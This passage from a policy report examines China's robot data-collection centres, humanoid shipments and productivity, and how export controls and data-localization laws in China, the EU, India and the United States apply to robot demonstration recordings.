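CAICT is much less positive. It finds that the recordings are hard to combine because the robots, sensors and sampling rates vary and centres define the same task differently. Even published collections have basic faults. When Alibaba's Qwen team checked the recordings from one make of arm in the open dataset RoboMIND, 81% failed a test of whether the commands matched the robot's movements.

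Companies also have reasons to keep their recordings private. Nearly every Chinese developer runs its own data factory, according to CAICT, and treats its recording methods as trade secrets. Buyers can't easily check quality before they pay, and it is often unclear whether the site, the robot's owner or the operator owns a recording. Some data is still shared or sold. AgiBot has released a large open dataset, JD.com has published 1,680 hours of head-camera video, and in early 2026 the Jiangsu data exchange handled what CAICT calls the country's first exchange sale of an embodied-AI dataset.

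China's industry ministry worked with more than 120 institutes and companies to draw up a system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI, partly in response to isolated data (Wang and Zhang, 2026). According to Xinhua, the first industry standard for the quality of embodied-AI datasets was due to take effect on November 1, 2026. Standards can make new recordings easier to combine, but old recordings will still lack any sensor readings that weren't captured at the time.

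### What Reuters found in Liuzhou

The most detailed outside account of a state centre is a Reuters investigation, *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job* (Chen, Baptista and Park, 2026). Its reporters visited a centre in Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, in April 2026. They saw more than 100 humanoids in rows and a dozen trainers guiding some of them through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. At Wuhan's rate, a dozen trainers would produce about 17 usable hours of data a day.

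The previous October, UBTech had won the contract to equip the centre. TechNode (2025) puts the value of what appears to be the same contract at 126 million yuan, or about $17 million. The centre hopes to sell its recordings to factories. However, three members of staff told Reuters that it depended on subsidies and had no clear path to profit, because running costs were high and buyers paid little.

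A new trainer at Liuzhou might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced one 50. At half a minute per attempt, an experienced trainer would produce about 19 usable movements in an eight-hour shift. Shijingshan's figures imply 160 records per trainer per day. Either Liuzhou is far less productive or the two centres define "usable" differently. The second explanation is quite possible, since CAICT says that some centres discard only complete failures while others reject anything that departs from the prescribed movement.

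CAICT thinks the finances are poor even in the best case. It concludes that a centre that costs 50 million yuan to build would take more than three years to recover the investment from data sales if it sold all of its 100,000 hours of data every year. Simple recordings made without a robot sell for about 100 yuan ($15) an hour, and robot recordings sell for several hundred to over a thousand yuan.

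### Who bought the humanoids?

MERICS puts China's 2025 output of humanoid robots at 12,800, about 90% of the world total. Other counts differ depending on what analysts include. Xinhua gives 14,400 shipments, about 80% of the total, and Reuters cites a BofA estimate of about 20,000 worldwide, 95% of them Chinese. According to Fortune (2026), AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

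Few of these robots were used in factories. MERICS lists training centres and research laboratories first among their users, ahead of logistics and manufacturing. Bernstein analysts estimate that data-collection centres bought about a fifth of the robots shipped in 2025. Thairath, a Thai news site, cites a Financial Times report that education and research customers supplied nearly three quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

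The state's share has grown since then. Reuters added up nearly 1,000 completed public tenders for its investigation, published in full in the Daily Observer as *Humanoid robots aren't ready to take jobs yet* (2026). Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million in the first half of 2025 and $6 million in the first half of 2024. In April the power company State Grid said it would spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs. UBTech signed new contracts worth at least $123 million with state-owned companies in the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than it earned from humanoids in the whole year.

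Humanoid output keeps rising. *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems* (Li, 2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 77.9% of them Chinese. China's industry ministry says production had passed 40,000 by the end of June, which is consistent with IDC's figures if the ministry is counting all years together. The ministry expects more than 100,000 in 2026 alone. Chinese makers would have to build about 80,000 in six months to reach that, but Morgan Stanley forecasts only 50,000 deliveries for the year.

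### How well do they work?

Zhu Kai, the general manager of the Shijingshan centre, told The Standard that fewer than 5% of the 23,000 humanoids that China shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical jobs on a production line. That is fewer than 1,150 robots, while the national goal is to have 10,000 in commercial use by the end of the year. Zhu, whose centre sells real-world data, blamed a shortage of good data of this kind.

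The available measures of speed come mostly from the people who make or train the robots.

| Robots | Who gave the figure | Output compared with a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids doing simple tasks at Liuzhou | A member of staff | 20% |
| UBTech's Walker S2 | The company, January 2026 | At most 50% |
| Robots trained at Shijingshan, in real workplaces | The centre's director | About 70% |
| Figure 03, sorting parcels in the United States | Gasgoo, from a livestream | 52 to 69%, or 17 to 23% |

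UBTech's founder also said humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. MERICS's *UBTech* describes the company's partnerships with large manufacturers, including Airbus, as pilots and concept tests. Shijingshan's figure covers heavy, repetitive work such as moving boxes, and the director said the robots couldn't yet tighten precision screws.

Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) reports that three Figure robots handled about 249,600 packages in 200 hours, or nearly 21 a minute, while a person sorts 30 to 40. Each robot worked at half to two thirds of human speed if they took turns at one station, or at about a fifth if all three worked at once. American companies have few robots at work, but their best published results are in the same range as the Chinese ones. Figure has also tested robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg,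 South Carolina, and Tesla's Optimus moves battery trays and sorts parts in Tesla's Texas factory.

Even the Zeekr factory, where UBTech's robots worked as a team in 2025, doesn't depend on them. Zeekr's parent company, Geely, told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line." A better commercial case is the wheeled humanoid that Galbot has put in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities, where speed matters less than on a car assembly line. By the company's count, it picks a product in about a minute and succeeds more than 95% of the time.

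### Are the centres a waste of money?

Critics say that the centres spend heavily to record the same few tasks. CAICT, whose parent ministry promotes the programme, says that centres choose tasks that are easy to record and show to visitors, so most household recordings consist of folding clothes and towels or tidying desks. A desk-tidying dataset may include only a few kinds of desk and arrangement. Nobody has recorded enough of harder jobs, such as taking tangled wet laundry out of a machine and hanging it up.

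The research on variety supports the critics. Shijingshan's 60,000 hours would average 3,750 hours for each of its 16 scenes, while EgoScale covered about 6,000 tasks with a third as many hours. EgoScale usually used 100 demonstrations per job for post-training. At that rate, eight million records a year would be enough for 80,000 jobs, but in October 2025 the centre's robots had mastered a little over 20 basic skills.

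Political incentives make the problem worse. The two agencies behind the June campaign have promised favourable treatment to regions and companies with strong robot-training programmes, which rewards a city for opening a centre even if nobody wants its recordings. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that local governments, many of them already deep in debt, may duplicate one another's work. The $230 million that governments spent in the first half of 2026 could instead have bought 4.6 million to 15 million hours of head-camera video, at $15 to $50 an hour.

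Defenders of China's robotics spending usually point to electric cars, where provinces wasted enormous sums on competing carmakers but China still ended up with world-leading companies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that "waste is not an accident in this model" but a way of discovering which companies can survive. Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai, argued that developers need data to build good models and a large number of robots to collect it.

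Wu's argument is weaker now that head cameras and handheld grippers collect useful data without robots. The comparison with cars is also imperfect because, as Reuters points out, cars were a mature product that drivers already wanted when China expanded production. A narrow recording made in 2026 may be of little use by 2028, particularly if robots at work start supplying better data. CAICT expects centres that only sell recordings to lose their competitive edge when that happens.

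The reply is more convincing about the robots. Guaranteed orders let manufacturers build up production and cut costs. The average price of Leju's Kuavo, the model at Shijingshan, fell 26% in 2025 to about $46,000. Cheaper robots reduce the cost of every later hour of teleoperation, and the suppliers will probably outlast many of the 150 or so companies that now make humanoids. Some centres could also survive as places to test robots before customers accept them, as CAICT recommends. If the programme succeeds, the cheaper robots and experienced suppliers will probably be worth more than the recordings.

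### Programmes outside China

The United States leaves most of the spending to private investors. CAICT's survey of foreign centres lists the robot maker Apptronik's site in Austin and a data factory in Massachusetts where the start-up Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots, as many as Shijingshan. The federal government's most forceful recent step came in July 2026, when the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, citing the risk of disruption and cyberattacks. The ban protects American manufacturers from cheaper rivals but raises the cost of collecting data for laboratories that had relied on Chinese machines. Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, San Diego, and even Boston Dynamics had bought such robots to develop software.

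South Korea's government has concentrated on models and robots. In April 2025 its industry ministry formed the K-Humanoid Alliance, which brings together robot makers, component suppliers and universities. The alliance planned to develop a shared AI model for robots by 2028, with more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) of public and private investment by 2030. The country's best-known recording site belongs to a private company, LG Electronics, which has converted a research campus in Seoul into a centre with replica homes and factories where its household robots collect data. Chinese hardware is also spreading in South Korea. At the RoboCup football tournament for robots, which the country hosted in July 2026, almost every humanoid team used Chinese machines, according to a manager at the Korean manufacturer AeiROBOT.

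Japan has come closest to paying for shared recordings. In 2025 its industry ministry began funding the AI Robot Association, a group of companies and researchers that collects robot data for common use and trains an open model on it. Pooling data avoids some of the duplication that CAICT describes, if members contribute recordings they would rather keep to themselves.

The European Union has mainly tried to get companies to use AI. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 drew about €1 billion from existing programmes for ten or so sectors, including robotics, so robot data can receive only a small part of it. Individual institutions do more to gather data. The Technical University of Munich, a public university, is building a training centre called RoboGym with the German robot maker Neura Robotics, where humanoids will record industrial and household tasks.

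The IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,370 crore rupees ($1.25 billion), funds processors, Indian-built general-purpose models and a platform for public datasets. It has no separate budget line for robot demonstrations.

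## What do export controls cover, and what do they miss?

Governments have spent heavily on gathering demonstration data but have done little to stop it from crossing borders. Neither the United States nor China appears to require an export licence for demonstration data as a category. American controls concentrate on the chips used to train AI models. China controls some of the materials in robot motors, and a draft published in October 2026 would extend its controls to its most advanced AI. Footage of factory work can still need a licence if it reveals how to make something whose production technology a government already controls.

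### How an export control works

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain things abroad. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. Whether a seller needs a licence depends mostly on the item, the country it is going to and the organisation that will use it.

Suppose a robot maker in Hangzhou orders 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the number that Yu and colleagues used to train their ScaleVLA policies. The department identifies powerful chips by their total processing performance:

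TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), roughly 15,800. That is above the main threshold of 4,800, so shipping one to China requires a licence. The H200 qualifies for case-by-case review under a January 2026 rule, which covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed under a set limit. The GB200 processors used for EgoScale have a TPP of about 40,000, and officials normally refuse licences for chips that powerful.

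The seller must also check the buyer. Sellers need a licence to send many more goods, in some cases even an ordinary laptop, to organisations on the department's Entity List. In June 2026 the department put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's government.

China requires licences for certain goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The commerce ministry lists them each year, and its *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. China also names particular foreign users on an export control list. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the additions included Jaia Robotics and the military-vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense.

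The other set covers know-how through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export ("prohibited") or may export only with a licence ("restricted"). CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, includes several battery-manufacturing technologies that China added in July 2025.

### What each government controls

The table lists what a company needs to train and build a robot. "Draft" marks China's proposals of October 2026.

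| What a robot maker needs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Yes, with case-by-case review for some chips and likely refusal for the best | Not finished chips. Draft: designs for advanced chips and technology for very large clusters |
| Chips inside robots | Mostly no, unless the buyer is on a list | Not finished chips. Draft: designs for advanced chips |
| Model weights | Open weights no. Orders against particular closed models are possible | Draft: the largest and most capable models, and those trained on protected data. Public weights exempt |
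| Simulation software | No specific control, but listed buyers may need a licence | No specific control |
| Demonstration recordings | Only if they reveal controlled technology | Only if they reveal controlled technology |
| Recording and labelling services | Mostly no | No specific control |
| Robots and parts | A few specialised robots | Some rare-earth magnets, and dual-use goods for listed users |

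US export rules on model weights have changed several times. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The government can still restrict individual models. The Shenzhen bulletin reported that the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models in June 2026, and a later issue reported that by early July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. A Chinese company that steers its robots with an American frontier model could therefore lose access at short notice, but a company that has downloaded an open-weight backbone can keep using it.

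Simulation software could be similarly vulnerable. Nvidia has released much of its robot simulation software as open source, which makes a ban difficult, but Chinese users still want updates. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abruptly required licences to sell chip-design software to China, then lifted the requirement within six weeks.

American export controls mostly don't cover labelling because they regulate goods, software and technology more than services. An American company could label clips for a Chinese robot maker without a licence, as long as no controlled information changed hands and the work didn't support certain weapons, military or chip-making activities.

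Few robots need an American export licence, and those that do are unusual kinds, such as robots built to withstand heavy radiation or to work safely around explosives. Washington has been more active on imports. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from a Japanese centre that studies trade security, reports that the US Federal Communications Commission in principle barred the import and sale of foreign-made advanced robots. In August 2026 China responded to this and other American measures by tightening controls on drone-related exports to the United States and retaliating against seven American companies.

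Among robot parts, China has the strongest hold over the magnets in motors. Since April 2025, it has required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong when they get hot. It announced much wider controls that October. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains that some of them would apply to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. China then suspended those measures until November 10, 2026, so the April rules better indicate what a buyer faces.

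China depends on foreign suppliers for some precision parts. According to MERICS, Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. Germany and Japan could restrict exports of these screws more effectively than the United States.

### Why Jetson modules are outside the main controls

American chip controls focus on chips that can train large models in data centres, which Nvidia's Jetson modules do poorly. MERICS explains that the modules have plenty of computing power but move data in and out of memory slowly and lack the connections to other chips that such training requires. Jetson Thor's memory bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second, compared with 4,800 for an H200.

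The export rules exempt chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, provided their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second for its best Jetson Thor module, and multiplying that by four bits gives a TPP of 8,280. But Nvidia's figure includes calculations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, and the rules don't count those. If including them doubles the figure, as it usually does for Nvidia's chips, the legal TPP is about 4,140, which is below the limit.

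A successor only 16% faster would therefore exceed the limit, and exporting it to China would require a licence or at least advance notice to the US government. Nvidia faced the same limit in 2023 with a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and made a slightly slower version for China. It could do the same with its robot chips, which would leave Chinese robots a little less capable than American ones but still able to run policies with a few billion parameters.

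The US government could change this by lowering the threshold, removing the exemption or putting specific robot makers on the Entity List. In May 2025, members of the House select committee on China asked the government to investigate Unitree over alleged military ties. Listing the company would cut off its supply of Jetson modules even if the chip rules stayed the same.

A general ban would affect Chinese robot makers quickly, but it would also strongly encourage them to buy from Chinese chip designers such as Horizon Robotics, and Nvidia would lose a growing market. This trade-off would probably be better for Washington after Chinese robots have become useful than while most of them are in training centres.

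### When is a recording a controlled technology?

American export regulations define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or repairing an item. The information can take any form, including photographs and what a visitor learns by looking around a factory. A video of a production process can therefore legally count as technology.

Most factory footage still needs no export licence, because the level of control depends on the item being made. Shoba Kirubakaran's video shows how to pack aprons, which are not export-controlled. A recording of someone assembling a washing machine would not need a licence either.

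Export controls could cover some video from a jet-engine plant. The American list includes technology for making the cooling holes that keep turbine parts from overheating, but only information that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. A clip showing the settings on the drilling machine might reveal such information, while a clip of a worker stacking finished blades would not. Video from factories that make advanced chip-making equipment would need similar care, and military products come under a separate, stricter set of rules.

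A lawyer could also argue that demonstrations are technology for developing the robot that learns from them. Even if officials accepted this, recordings used to train ordinary humanoids would remain uncontrolled because those robots aren't on the list. To control demonstrations in general, the government would have to add a new category, either for the recordings or for general-purpose robots and the technology behind them.

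The rules do not cover published information that the public can get without restrictions on sharing it. Build AI's factory collections seem to qualify as published, because their licence lets users redistribute the files. The regulations apply only to items with some American connection, such as being in the United States or originating there. Video that an Indian company records in Karur and sells directly to a developer in Shanghai would normally have no such connection.

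The rules on controlled footage also apply inside the United States. If a company in California shows it to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to China. Robotics laboratories with international staff would have to decide who may open which files.

Chinese footage could run into the same problem under the catalogue of technologies. A head camera in a battery-materials plant might capture a process that China already restricts. The October draft would add 12 solar technologies, including methods for making a new type of solar cell with perovskite materials. If the draft takes effect, footage may be hardest to export from the industries where China leads, while garment and packaging factories could sell theirs freely.

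### China's draft of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) groups the AI items under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It has no heading for embodied AI or training datasets.

The draft would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restrict those trained on its "important data", according to the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang* (2026). Both terms come from China's data-security law, which also determines whether any factory footage falls under them. If some does, a robot company could be free to sell its robots abroad but need a licence to export the large model they run on. This seems to be the closest either government has come to controlling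 demonstration data.

The size thresholds would hardly affect robot developers. The rules would restrict a model's core technology if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's ten most capable models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the largest backbone in ScaleVLA, has just over a quarter of the 2 trillion parameters. EgoScale used 256 processors, each capable of about 2.5 quadrillion calculations a second, which would need almost five years at full speed to reach 10²⁶. The cluster rules start at 10,000 accelerator chips, about 40 times as many as EgoScale used.

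The rules on agents could come closer to covering robotics. One test covers systems that can make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, which might describe software that coordinates a group of factory robots. But the system would also have to beat 90% of people on standard game benchmarks, and either plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least ten agents at once. *Nanfengchuang* treats this as a rule about military technology that might also cover the AI behind strategy games.

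Several exemptions would help companies that sell robots. According to the ministry's spokesperson, the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology. Xinhua reports that they also don't cover access through an app or programming interface, or small models running on a user's own device. A Chinese humanoid that runs its control model on board would probably be exempt both as a product and because the model runs on the device. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, although a company that used its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

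The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or an academic paper. A company open-sourcing a listed technology for the first time would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let it go ahead once it had reported the release. AgiBot's open dataset and Alibaba's published backbones would therefore stay available to robot makers everywhere.

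The public could comment until November 15, 2026. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list, including transfers under way on October 16. They must register if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The form covers the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value.

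The rule on changes of control has a recent precedent in Manus, an AI-agent company that began in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to undo the sale, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. A robotics start-up with a valuable collection of recordings might expect similar scrutiny if an American company tried to buy it, even though the recordings aren't on the draft list.

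### The case for licensing recordings

The data-advantage argument is that data is the scarcest ingredient in robot learning. If so, export controls on it seem natural. The case is strongest for small, specialised collections, such as the 296 hours that Mimic Robotics and BMW recorded with real car parts, because outsiders can't easily reproduce them and the footage may reveal how a company makes its products.

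A licence requirement would have to apply before demonstration recordings left the country, because a developer can train a robot's control policy on them, delete them, and still keep nearly all of their benefit. Companies already guard their most valuable recordings, so the requirement would matter mainly when a company wanted to sell its data or the whole business.

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argued in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that regular updates to the export control catalogue help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. The same reasoning could apply to factory recordings, especially since Alexandr Wang says many American companies train their robots on Chinese data.

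### The case against

Chips are easier to control than recordings because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. *Egocentric-100K* takes up about 25 terabytes, so it would fit on one large hard drive or take a little over two days to send over a one-gigabit connection. Officials can't recover a file once someone has copied it, and a buyer can disguise where it came from.

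Much of the general footage is already public, and requiring export licenses for new releases wouldn't change that. A developer who lost access to Chinese head-camera video could have similar video recorded in India or Vietnam.

American export controls on demonstration data would achieve even less than Chinese ones, since Chinese developers can record their own data in China. China could do more harm by withholding its recordings, but its developers would lose sales and access to shared international collections.

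American research depends on Chinese hardware as well. Zheng and colleagues, who include Nvidia staff, ran EgoScale's main experiments on a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled two-armed robot made in China. They then used another Chinese robot, Unitree's G1, where pretraining on human video raised success rates by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks tested. Price is one reason to use such machines. MERICS puts the G1 at about €11,650, while Boston Dynamics' Atlas costs more than €120,000. If the United States restricted recordings and China responded by restricting robots, American laboratories would find it harder to collect their own data.

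The industry's own proposals, such as An's for sharing data across borders, mostly go in the other direction.

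## Can data-localization rules keep the recordings at home?

Data-localization rules can keep some raw footage in a country, but they do little to stop the skills that robots learn from it from being exported. China's rules are the strictest, and even there most factory video could probably leave once a company had removed the workers' faces and voices. Rules in the European Union and India protect workers' privacy rather than a national stock of recordings. The United States restricts sales of Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other countries, but its definitions of sensitive data mostly exclude ordinary footage of hands at work.

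### What the law sees in a recording

An apron packer's headband camera rarely films her own face, but it may record her voice, as the tailors near Delhi discovered, and the faces of colleagues who walk past. China, the EU and India treat information about an identifiable person as personal data, so the raw clip qualifies.

Stricter rules often apply to biometric data, but showing a face doesn't by itself make a clip biometric. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), in *隐私保护的重塑* ("Reshaping privacy protection"), distinguishes footage in which a face appears by accident from systems that detect people, tell them apart or confirm who they are. The legal risk rises sharply when a company extracts facial features to identify or track someone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws a similar line.

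Hands are harder to classify. Few people could recognize a worker from her hands alone, but a tattoo, a ring or a known workstation might identify her. Build AI's collections label each clip by factory and worker, so anyone who also had the factory's shift records might be able to match the labels to names.

A clip can also contain trade secrets, such as the layout of a production line or a customer's unreleased design. Trade-secret law lets the owner act against people who take such information without permission. It doesn't stop the owner from selling the information abroad, so a government can't use this law to keep footage in the country.

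### The rules in China

China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, grades data by the harm that a leak could do. A company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes important data as data on particular subjects, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The industry ministry's data-security measures, in force since 2023, likewise sort factory data into ordinary, important and core. An anonymous video of someone packing aprons would normally be ordinary data, which companies can freely send abroad.

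The Personal Information Protection Law covers anything that identifies a worker. An employer may use the staff data it needs to manage its workforce, but training robots is a different purpose and would generally require the worker's consent, plus separate consent to send the data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, the procedure for sending data abroad depends on how many people's data a company has sent out since January 1 of the current year.

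| What the company sends abroad | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
| Ordinary personal data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000 | Government security assessment |
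| Any important data | Government security assessment |

Suppose a Chinese company owned a collection like *Egocentric-100K*, with 14,228 workers whose faces and voices were still recognisable. If officials regarded the recordings as sensitive, the company would need a security assessment before sending them abroad. If it first removed the faces, voices and worker labels thoroughly enough to make the footage anonymous, it might need no procedure.

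Free-trade zones add their own "negative lists" of data that needs approval, and companies registered there can export other data without these procedures. The Beijing government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* has a chapter on AI training data that raises the threshold for a security assessment to 50,000 people for images and sound containing sensitive information, but the chapter expressly excludes video. The safer reading is that the ordinary thresholds still apply to video, so a company with data on 14,228 workers could need only a contract to export still pictures but a full assessment to export the clips.

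### The rules in the EU, India and the United States

The GDPR has no category like important data and no general ban on sending personal data abroad. A company needs a legal ground for making a recording, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the worker's rights don't outweigh. It also needs a safeguard for sending the recording abroad. American companies can join a framework that the EU approved in 2023. To send data to China, a company normally signs standard contract clauses and has to check whether the Chinese authorities could access the data.

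The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU regardless of whose data they handle. A developer in Munich who trains on Build AI's videos therefore has to follow it, even though the workers in them live in Asia.

Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a factory that uses a connected robot can obtain the data the robot generates and pass it to another company. The robot's maker needs a contract with the factory before it uses any of the non-personal data. This weakens the maker's control over what its robots record in European factories, but a rival gains little, because the recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product. The act seems to help less with head-camera footage, since it excludes audiovisual content that users record.

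India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 and published the detailed rules on November 13, 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs the GDPR*, 2026). The act will be fully in force by May 2027 (Kazia and Kittane, *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework*, 2026). Personal data may go abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. The government can also order the biggest data handlers to keep specified kinds of personal data in India, but no such order seems to cover factory recordings.

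The American rule is the only one of the four aimed at particular foreign countries. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits some transactions and restricts others. CU Anschutz's compliance guide, *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, lists the countries of concern as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.205* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 1,000 US persons for biometric identifiers and 1,000 US devices for precise locations. A company can't avoid the rule by blurring or encrypting the data, since *§ 202.206* (2025) covers bulk sensitive data even when anonymous.

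Factory video will rarely reach the biometric threshold, because faces, voices and gaits count only when a system uses them to recognise people. Location data is more likely to be a problem. If an app for filming housework logged the exact positions of 1,500 American phones, the company couldn't sell those records to a Chinese robot maker, but it could sell the same videos without location data or biometric identifiers.

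| | Footage that identifies workers | Footage made anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| China | Can leave with consent and whatever procedure the numbers require | Free to leave unless it is important data |
| EU | Can leave with a legal ground and a safeguard | Free to leave |
| India | Can leave unless the government restricts the destination | Free to leave |
| United States | Free to leave, except bulk sensitive data going to countries of concern | The same exception applies |

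### An American start-up in an Indian garment factory

If a San Francisco start-up films 1,000 tailors in Tirupur and wants the video in California, it will be responsible for the data under Indian law because it decides what the footage is for. This holds even if the factory's managers hand out the cameras.

It then needs a legal ground. *Doing Business In... 2026* (Ramachandran, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists consent and certain legitimate uses, including employment-related purposes. An employer might rely on the employment ground to film for a safety check. Selling the video to robot developers is hard to describe as part of employing tailors. The start-up would therefore need consent from people who knew the purpose and could refuse, which a brief announcement on the factory floor wouldn't provide.

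Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much of the footage the act covers. Narendran, in *Indians training robots who may take over*, argues that the trade is mostly legal, because blurring the faces leaves only hands and motion, which are not personal data. The Human Rights Research Center reports that Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, thinks parts of the collection process may fall under the act. Both could be right, since the act would cover the raw recording but might not cover the clip once the faces are blurred. Egolab's "labour efficiency report" is much harder to defend as anonymous, because it links idle time to particular cameras, and a manager knows who wore them.

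The start-up can easily send the files to California because India hasn't restricted transfers to the United States. The American rule doesn't apply because the tailors aren't US persons, and the start-up could also resell the video in Shanghai. A clothing brand might object if the clips showed next season's designs, but it would have to rely on its contract with the factory.

Most of the act's duties don't bind companies until May 2027, so they didn't apply when start-ups gathered video in Indian factories in 2026.

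### A foreign carmaker filming its plant in China

Suppose a German carmaker has 50 assembly workers in its Chinese plant wear cameras for a 40-hour week, and wants to send the 2,000 hours of video to its robotics team in Munich.

The carmaker first has to decide whether the video is "important data." In February 2026, eight Chinese ministries published guidelines on exporting car-industry data, and the guidelines took effect on July 1, according to Mondaq. For production, they list bills of materials and the source code of programs that control manufacturing, according to a DLA Piper (2026) summary. They don't list video of assembly workers.

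But two open-ended provisions could cover the video. First, technical material of the listed kinds counts as important if it could affect the industry's competitiveness, and Han Kun (2026) points out in *行稳致远* that this test has no list or numerical threshold. A video showing every part and the order of assembly could reveal much of what a bill of materials does. Second, the guidelines cover data from unlisted activities if it meets any of their criteria, one of which is 2,000 hours or more of raw footage of real surroundings. That criterion usually applies to automated-driving data, but the 50 workers would reach it in one week.

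Under the 2024 transfer rules, companies need not treat data as important for export unless the authorities have told them it is or have said so publicly. The car guidelines are one such public statement, so the carmaker would be wise to ask the regulator whether its recordings are covered.

The workers' own data raises a smaller problem. The rules exempt staff data that a multinational needs to manage its personnel, but training robots isn't personnel management. If the faces and voices are ordinary personal data, the carmaker doesn't have to file a contract or get certification, because 50 workers are far below the 100,000 threshold. If officials consider the faces and voices sensitive, it has to do one or the other. Beijing's list treats video of drivers and passers-by as sensitive, so a cautious lawyer would probably file. Either way, the carmaker has to inform the workers and assess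 the risks to their privacy.

Giving people abroad access to data stored in China counts as an export, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. Even if the files stayed on a server in China, the engineers in Munich would have to go through the same procedure to watch the clips.

They could, however, train the robot's policy in China. Han Kun advises companies to process raw images, sound and movement records in China or on the device, and to send abroad only things like anonymous statistics, fault codes and the necessary model parameters, which are the main thing a robot team would want.

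### A German plant and its works council

If the same carmaker filmed its workers in Germany, the workers' elected representatives would have a say, though no official would ask whether the video affected the industry's competitiveness. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff, which includes head cameras. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore delay the cameras and bargain over pay, deletion dates and a ban on using the footage to measure performance, but it can't block them permanently. The law also lets the council bring in an expert when the employer wants to use AI.

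The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements with works councils must meet the GDPR's requirements in full. The carmaker could ask workers for consent, but their consent may not count as free when their employer is asking. Under German law, consent is more likely to count as free if the worker gains something from it, so a bonus for volunteers would strengthen the carmaker's position. The carmaker would also have to switch off the microphones, because recording private conversations without permission is a crime in Germany.

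Volunteers may withdraw their consent, so the carmaker needs a key that links clips to people in order to delete one person's footage. As long as it holds the key, the footage remains personal data. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. The company could therefore be exporting personal data that an American customer without the key doesn't have to treat as personal, although lawyers will argue about how broadly the ruling applies.

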